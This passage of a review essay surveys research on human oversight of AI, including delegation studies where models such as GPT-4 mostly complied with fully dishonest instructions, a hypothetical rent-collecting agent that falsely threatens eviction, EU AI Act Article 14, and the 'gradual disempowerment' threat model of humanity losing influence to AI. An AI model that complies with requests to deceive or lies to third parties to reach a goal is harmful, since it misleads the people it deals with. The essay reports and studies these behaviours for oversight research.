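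The scale may exaggerate the difference, however. If only the accuracy end of the scale counts as honest, a person choosing at random would be honest one time in seven, or 14%, about the rate Köbis and colleagues found. But participants evidently weren't choosing at random, because between a third and a half cheated as much as they could. Some may have assumed that any option the researchers offered was acceptable. Employees could assume the same about a "maximise revenue" setting in software their employer bought.

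In other studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human or an AI agent. There was only some evidence that they asked for more dishonesty from AI than from humans. But when the instructions were fully dishonest, human agents complied 42% of the time in the die-roll task, while GPT-4 complied 93% of the time. In a game about reporting income for tax, the figures were 26% and 61%. Both human and AI agents followed honest instructions in more than 96% of cases.

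An employee's conscience can therefore act as a safeguard that is lost when a machine does the work. A manager who wants 100 false invoices has to find staff willing to write them, and anyone she asks might refuse or report her. The models in these studies, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Refusing an openly dishonest request is also easier than recognising that a vague one will lead to dishonesty.

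### Feeling responsible for what a computer does

*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) tested whether people feel they cause what happens when a computer carries out their instructions. The study distinguished an immediate feeling of "I did that" from a judgement made on reflection. It measured the feeling using intentional binding, an effect in which the time between a person's voluntary action and its result seems shorter than it was.

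In the main experiment, participants pressed a key, a computer voice said "left" or "right", and a cartoon ghost then moved in that direction to win or lose points. In one condition they chose the direction, and in the other the computer picked it at random. Data from 47 people showed binding between the key press and the voice, but not between the voice and the ghost's movement. Being able to choose the direction made no difference to this, but it did affect what people said afterwards. Those who had chosen a winning direction mostly judged that they had caused the movement, while those who had left the direction to the computer mostly judged that they hadn't.

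The lack of binding may not mean that people felt detached from the outcome, because the second interval began with the computer's voice rather than the participant's own action. The judgements are easier to interpret and were also reasonable, since nobody who pressed the space bar had selected the random direction. Moving a ghost is very different from sending an agent to negotiate with suppliers for a day, as Didion and colleagues accept. Still, people who give an agent specific instructions will probably find it easier to see the result as their own. Didion and colleagues recommend designs that make people stop and consider their responsibility, because people may not feel it instinctively.

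### Profiting from wrongdoing that nobody requested

Suppose a manager at a letting agency tells an AI agent to collect overdue rent by Friday, and the agent falsely warns tenants that they will be evicted the next day. The rent comes in. The manager can sincerely say she never asked for lies, but she has benefited from them and would have been pleased with the result if no tenant had complained.

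Companies have already faced accusations over systems that probably nobody had told to cheat. The Max Planck Institute gives the example of a ride-hailing app whose pricing algorithm encouraged drivers to move to create an artificial shortage, which raised fares. It also mentions a rental platform whose profit-maximising tool allegedly fixed prices unlawfully.

A person who gives an AI system a vague goal is still responsible if they could foresee how the system might pursue it and could easily have ruled that out. In Köbis and colleagues' studies, the most effective safeguard was a user instruction explicitly forbidding cheating in the task at hand. The letting manager could have added "Do not threaten eviction or state anything false" in seconds, so leaving it out was at least careless. Leaving it out because lies might work would be much worse.

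This safeguard is limited because Köbis and colleagues found that general appeals to ethics worked less well than specific prohibitions, and nobody can list every form of dishonesty in advance. Developers are better placed to make agents refuse common kinds of fraud, whatever the user asks for. If an agent does something its user could not reasonably have expected, she may deserve no blame. She should still return any money she gained, because being blameless does not always entitle a person to keep a gain. Requiring this would also give users less reason to avoid finding out how their agents get results.

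### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. These include many systems used in hiring, education, credit and policing, as well as AI used as a safety component in certain products. The requirement would normally cover an agent that screens job applicants but not one that tidies code.

Under Article 14, a provider, the company that develops a system or has it developed, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

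- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

The provider must build in oversight measures where this is technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a recruitment agent rejects 400 applicants, its provider must have made it possible for someone to understand and reverse those decisions, and the employer must choose that person and give them the power to do so. An employer that gives that person four hours to review all 400 rejections, or 36 seconds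 each, would have trouble arguing that it had provided enough support.

The Act does not generally require a person to approve every action. A company could use an automated check for routine steps while a trained employee monitors the agent and can stop it. This flexibility is useful because the Anthropic test suggests that individual approvals may add very little protection.

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. On that timetable, an employer that uses an agent to screen applicants does not yet have to meet the oversight requirements.

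### Can a duty of oversight make things worse?

In a 2022 article, Ben Green examined 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight that such policies require, and that the policies therefore help legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer criticism of an inaccurate fraud-detection algorithm by saying that a caseworker makes the final decision. If the caseworker rarely notices the algorithm's errors, the public is falsely reassured, and she becomes the obvious person to blame.

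Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then be able to review the justification and evidence before the agency goes ahead. This would put the burden of proof on the institution rather than on the employee who clicks "approve".

Anthropic's two experiments support Green's doubts about human reviewers. Most testers approved a clearly dangerous command, and most analysts adopted whatever choice the agent had been assigned to favour. But oversight can work when the task suits the overseer. It did in the Swedish breast-screening trial, where radiologists could check the AI's marks against the image. So the evidence supports Green's demand for proof that oversight works more than it supports a general conclusion that people can't oversee AI.

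Article 14 meets some of his objections. It requires providers to design systems that people can oversee, and the Act requires deployers to give overseers real authority. Article 14 deals less well with automation bias, because people can be aware of a bias and still fail to resist it, as the trial of physicians trained in AI literacy suggests.

The larger weakness is that a company can satisfy much of the list with a clear manual, a stop button and a trained employee without knowing how many errors that employee catches. A regulator could ask for that number. To measure it, an employer might add 50 fictitious applications from well-qualified people, all marked as rejected, to its recruitment agent's output and count how many of those rejections the overseer reverses. If she reversed seven, about the same rate as Anthropic's testers, the employer could no longer tell rejected applicants that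 a person had properly checked the decision.

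## General frameworks for analysing, measuring and limiting the risk

An employer can test the oversight of one AI agent in one office by planting errors in its output and counting how many the overseer catches. Researchers have also proposed frameworks that apply wherever people and AI systems work together. Most of these offer good questions but little data. The main exception measures reliance by counting both the bad advice people accept and the good advice they reject, but it works only where someone can later establish the right answer. The most far-reaching claim is that many sensible decisions to delegate could together cause people to lose their collective influence. The proposed mechanism is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

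### Four criteria for keeping people in charge

*The coalescent architecture of agency* (2026) argues that four criteria predict whether people keep or lose their agency when they work with AI: how well they understand the subject, whether they can evaluate the output critically, whether they have the authority to override it, and who is held responsible for the result.

An observer in a bank could check each of these separately. She could have loan officers decide some applications without the software, insert a few bad recommendations among the good ones, and find out what happens to officers who overrule the software. She could also ask staff members individually who would be held responsible for a wrongful refusal, and check whether they all name the same person.

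The criteria fit some cases well. The officers who described Lavender, the Israeli target-recommendation system, said that reviewers could refuse a target but had neither the evidence nor the time to evaluate it. The criteria fit the case of George McGee, the driver in the Key Largo crash, less well. He understood Autopilot's limits, could brake at any time and accepted responsibility for driving safely, so he arguably met all four criteria while he was reaching for his phone. People don't always use the capacities they have, so an observer also has to measure what they do over a long shift with a system that is usually right.

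### How one failure leads to another

*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) describes work with AI in four successive stages. An organisation divides tasks between people and the system, people interact with it, they get feedback on how well it performs, and eventually the organisation builds it into its routines. Drawing on research in fields such as healthcare, journalism and defence, the paper sorts the risks into six groups: misplaced trust, mental overload, unclear accountability, loss of ability, conflicting goals, and anxiety about AI.

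The main argument is that these risks make one another worse. For example, a worker whose job shrinks to clicking "approve" misses more of the system's errors, and if nobody tells her which approvals were mistakes, she never learns when to distrust the system.

A remedy can also start a chain of failures. Suppose a nurse gets 20 alerts in a shift and spends a minute on each. The hospital then adds an explanation to every alert that takes another three minutes to read, so the alerts now take 80 minutes instead of 20. She will probably skim, and an explanation she hasn't read may make a wrong alert look better supported than it is. Ahmed and colleagues call this a paradox of explainable AI, in which explanations add to people's mental load and so encourage automation bias.

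Before adding a safeguard, an organisation should work out how it will affect everyone's workload. Ahmed and colleagues offer the full model as a hypothesis still to be tested. Its six groups are broad enough to fit almost any failure after the event, so a fair test would make a prediction in advance, for instance that nurses who get longer explanations will accept more wrong alerts within a month than nurses who get shorter ones.

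### Responsibility as something owed to others

When a failure passes through several people and systems, the usual ways of assigning responsibility may not fit. *Moral Responsibility in Complex Hybrid Intelligence Systems* (Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues) considers networks of people and AI whose behaviour nobody could work out by studying each part alone. In a large network, perhaps no individual had enough knowledge or control to deserve blame. Collective responsibility may not apply either, because most accounts of it require members to see themselves as a group, intend the outcome as a group, and contribute to it.

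One proposal is to think of responsibility as a relation between particular parties, and to focus mainly on the future. On this account, being responsible to someone for something means owing it to them to see that it happens.

In a hypothetical housing office, software began to rank complaints about damp too low. Nobody intended the resulting delay, and the clerk, the manager and the supplier had no shared aim. But the supplier could have a duty to warn the office before each update, and the manager could have a duty to tenants to check the rankings by hand each month. The most practical use of the idea is to write down such duties before anything goes wrong.

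Lyreskog and colleagues accept that their approach gives less weight to blame. That suits a hospital trying to improve, but a family whose child has spent the winter in a mouldy bedroom may reasonably want more than a promise of better checks. The approach also works poorly between strangers. A robotaxi company plainly owes a pedestrian something, even though they have no relationship to cultivate. Many systems are simpler than the networks Lyreskog and colleagues have in mind. In the Tesla case, for example, the jury could divide blame between the driver and the manufacturer because the evidence showed what each had known and could have done.

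### What 272 experts believe

None of these frameworks indicates how serious the risks are compared with other dangers from AI. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about this. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

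The experts considered 24 kinds of risk. For each one within their expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and then assuming practical, cost-effective precautions.

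Overreliance and unsafe use ranked 20th of the 24 risks by severity, but eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most. Loss of human agency, which the study treats as a separate risk, was not in the top five on either ranking. Even with precautions, the experts on average gave every risk at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Only five risks were above 10%, and neither overreliance nor loss of agency was among them, so the estimate for each was roughly 5–10%.

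The gap between 8th and 20th place may partly reflect how the study defined harm. Its scale covered ten areas, including physical injury, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms, but had no separate area for losing a skill or the ability to judge for oneself. A doctor's loss of the ability to find polyps unaided would affect the score only through the cancers that followed. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have weighed concerns the scale didn't fully capture, or that risks outside their own field may have seemed more striking.

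These percentages summarise beliefs, because nobody can yet count the catastrophes that overreliance will cause by 2030. The Polish colonoscopy researchers counted patients, so others could check their figures. Many of the experts had volunteered, and each rated the risks they specialised in, so they may have been more worried than most. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. The experts had also seen one another's answers, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than if they had answered independently.

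The study's experts judged AI users and the affected public the most vulnerable, but gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. One expert wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". Advice that only tells users to be more careful therefore relies on the people least able to reduce the risk.

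### Counting wrong acceptances and wrong rejections

Researchers can measure people's reliance on AI advice if they know the right answers. Suppose two doctors, Ana and Ben, each decide which of 100 skin marks need a biopsy, with advice from an AI that is correct for 80 of them. The choice is yes or no, so rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice | 78 | 62 |
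| Rejects right advice | 2 | 18 |
| Accepts wrong advice | 18 | 2 |
| Rejects wrong advice | 2 | 18 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 |

Both doctors are right 80 times, so a hospital that looked only at accuracy would treat them alike. But Ana relies on the AI too much, rejecting only 10% of its wrong advice, and Ben relies on it too little, rejecting 22.5% of its correct advice. A lecture on the mistakes AI makes might improve Ana's decisions but worsen Ben's, and he would benefit more from seeing how often the AI had been right when he overruled it.

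The two faults may also differ in how much harm they cause, which the table can't show. Accepting a wrong "no biopsy" or rejecting a correct "biopsy" could leave a cancer untreated. To compare the harm, a hospital would have to count those cases separately from needless biopsies.

If a doctor accepts correct advice from an AI, that doesn't prove the advice helped, because the doctor might have reached the same answer alone. Max Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed in 2023 that people record their own answer before they see the AI's. Researchers then calculate how often people switch to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, and how often they keep their own when theirs was right and the AI's was wrong.

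Suppose Ana's first answers were right for 70 of the 80 marks that the AI got right, and for 12 of the 20 that it got wrong. She switched to the AI's answer in 8 of the 10 cases where only the AI was right, but kept her own in just 2 of the 12 where only she was right. With the AI's advice she was right 80 times, two fewer than she would have been without it. Comparing her final score with the AI's would not have revealed this loss.

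Asking people for a first answer affects the measurement, since committing to one may make them harder to sway. Researchers also can't use the method for many personal and military decisions, because nobody can later establish the right answer.

A more basic objection is that a wrong acceptance isn't always a mistake in judgement. If Ana saw no sign of an error in the mark or the AI's output, it may have been sensible to follow a system that is right four times in five. Her score would then reflect the system's flaws as much as her own.

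### Designing systems that preserve competence and values

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue in *Autonomy by Design* that AI systems often give users no sign that something is wrong. With other tools, such signs tell a skilled person when to stop working by habit and examine the tool. A damaged shovel looks and feels wrong, and a radiologist running an MRI scan can see when the patient fails to hold their breath and knows the image will suffer. AI systems also fail in patterns, for example on inputs unlike their training data, but users usually can't recognise such inputs, and a system may report high confidence in a wildly wrong answer.

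Buijsman and colleagues see this as a threat to autonomy, which they define as making decisions and acting on values that are significantly one's own. They focus on autonomy in a particular field of skill, such as medicine or finance. This kind of autonomy requires authentic values and competence, including a sense of when one might be wrong.

AI can affect both. Financial professionals in one study they cite reported that, as they relied more on decision support, they knew less about their customers and how to do the work without it. Values might shift less noticeably. A loan officer might take her job to help small businesses but use software tuned to avoid defaults. After years of following it, she may come to see avoiding defaults as the purpose of the job without deciding that it should be. Such a change resembles situational disempowerment, but could build up over a career.

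Buijsman and colleagues recommend that developers specify the roles of the person and the system. They also recommend building in "defeaters", a philosopher's term for information that undermines a reason to believe something, such as a warning that a scan differs from those the system learned from. Training should protect people's skills, and well-chosen interruptions should make them reflect on what they value. For example, the loan officer's software might occasionally prompt her to rank a few applications by her own standards before it displays its scores.

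The warnings are the hardest part to deliver. A system that could reliably detect its own errors would make fewer of them, and Buijsman and colleagues accept that measuring an AI's uncertainty is still a serious challenge. If the warnings are often wrong, staff will learn to ignore them. Interruptions also take time, and a lender may not want its loan officers to question the software's recommendations.

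A patient could also object to preserving a doctor's autonomy if the AI alone made fewer errors than the doctor using it, since she could die from an error the AI would have avoided. Buijsman and colleagues partly answer this objection by regarding some losses of autonomy as harmless if people do better work with AI than they did alone. By the same reasoning, a doctor could hand a task over to the AI if this served patients better, provided someone could still tell when the system was failing.

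### Should some decisions stay with people however good AI becomes?

Most of the case for human control would weaken if AI made no more errors than experts, but Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that something would still be missing. She considers high-stakes decisions by people who already have duties to those affected, such as judges to defendants or doctors to patients. She excludes weapons and self-driving cars, where decisions are often too quick for a person to retake control.

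Susienka argues that a person sentenced to life in prison deserves to have the decision made and communicated by someone who appreciates what it means for their particular life. She calls this bearing the moral weight. Without it, the person is denied "recognition respect", the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for taking proper account of the fact that someone is a person when deciding how to treat them. This would be wrong even if every expert agreed with the sentence, so the problem is not a responsibility gap. Susienka adds that judges who hand over such decisions diminish themselves, because they give up responsibilities through which people develop their moral capacities.

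She concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should debate which ones. A court could comply by reserving sentencing for judges and giving them enough time to understand each defendant.

This is harder to accept if the AI is more accurate than the judges. Suppose human judges wrongly imprison 10 defendants in every 100 and an AI would wrongly imprison 5. Keeping the judges would wrongly imprison five more people in every 100, and it is hard to see how that respects their dignity. Susienka could reply that courts rarely know such error rates. Her own example is COMPAS, software that scores how likely offenders are to reoffend. Courts often relied on it far more than its makers intended, and it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. But she set out to address the case in which the AI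 is accurate and unbiased, and doubts about today's software don't settle that case.

Human decisions can also be perfunctory. A judge who sentences 40 people in a morning may bear very little of the moral weight of each decision, and a defendant might reasonably prefer software that considers the whole file. The argument therefore supports a right to a person's real attention more than a right to a human's formal approval. It is most convincing when humans and machines are similarly accurate and the person affected can waive the right. For example, a patient who wants the fastest answer should not have to wait a month for a doctor.

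### What large companies acknowledge

Many of these proposals rely on companies recognising the risks. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, October 2026) examined what 200 large companies had publicly acknowledged. These were the world's 100 largest listed companies and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. The researchers collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. They used a language model to find statements about the 24 risks from the Delphi study, and had people check every classification.

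Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62% acknowledged none (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%). Five risks made up more than half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud and scams, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity. Overreliance and loss of human agency were not among them. Most companies did not mention a risk even when the experts had judged their sector extremely vulnerable to it.

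The study counted a company as acknowledging a risk whether or not it described any response, so the figures don't measure how many companies act on the risks. Saeri and colleagues point out that a company may manage a risk without publishing anything about it, or publish a statement and do nothing. The sample also leaves out several leading AI developers that were not listed on a stock exchange.

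Compulsory reporting can change behaviour. When the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers, according to research that Saeri and colleagues cite. Loss of human judgement is harder to measure than emissions, but a company could still report how many planted errors its overseers catch and how well its staff perform without AI. Either figure would be more informative than a promise of "appropriate human oversight".

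### From sensible delegation to lost influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that every company could pass such checks while people as a whole lost influence over the institutions they live under. Many decisions to replace people with something cheaper or better would be enough to cause this. Most other accounts of humanity losing control to AI involve a sudden takeover by a system that seeks power.

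One framework starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and officials, and cultures need people to create them and pass them on. This need gives people leverage beyond their formal rights. For example, workers can strike, and officials can refuse to carry out cruel orders.

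Suppose a company replaces its clerks with AI agents that do the work at a tenth of the cost. Its competitors have to do the same or lose business. As this spreads, wages make up a smaller share of the economy, and the government gets more of its revenue from the companies that own the AI. A strike no longer threatens production or the budget. The government uses AI to draft its rules and decide claims, so fewer officials can object. Citizens get much of their news and political argument from AI systems owned by the same companies.

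Changes in one area speed up changes in the others, since economic power brings political influence and shapes culture, and both politics and culture affect what the law allows companies to do. People can still vote and choose what to buy, but these choices have less and less effect. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could become practically irreversible.

One objection is that citizens could own shares in AI companies and keep their votes, so they could live on the income and still control the state. This would help, but property and voting rights depend on institutions to enforce them, and the argument is that those institutions would have less reason to do so. Oil-rich states are a partial comparison. Some governments that live on oil revenue are not very accountable to citizens whose taxes they don't need. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil,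 and it remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive when citizens lose economic leverage, at least if the state still needs them for everything except tax revenue.

Another reply is that AI systems loyal to their users would warn them. A loyal assistant might well tell a company's owner that mass automation is bad for society. It would also tell her that if she alone holds back from automating, her competitors will take her customers. Only an agreement or a law that binds all the companies would solve that problem, and loyal assistants might make one easier to negotiate.

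There is also historical evidence against the argument. Machines replaced most farm labour in rich countries, and ordinary people gained political power over the same period. But those workers moved into factories and offices that still needed them. Whether the same could happen with AI therefore depends largely on whether it replaces nearly all valuable human work or leaves people with enough work that others need. Being needed doesn't guarantee political power either, since slave economies depended on enslaved people while denying them any influence.

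The Delphi study cites this argument to help explain why its experts expected power to remain concentrated even with precautions. The citation shows that the idea has influenced researchers, but it is not evidence that the process has begun.

If delegating work to AI had weakened people's influence over their governments, wages should make up a falling share of national income and of the tax base, though trade or weaker unions could also cause that. Researchers could get stronger evidence by comparing similar governments that delegate different amounts to AI. They could check whether those that delegate more become less responsive to elections, strikes and public complaints, and whether the difference appears only after the delegation.

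Another possible test is whether people can still reverse a decision to delegate work to AI. For example, a city council that uses AI to decide housing claims might vote to have its own staff decide them for a month. If the staff manage, the council can still choose whether to use AI. If nobody is left who knows how to assess a claim, the council can't carry out its vote.
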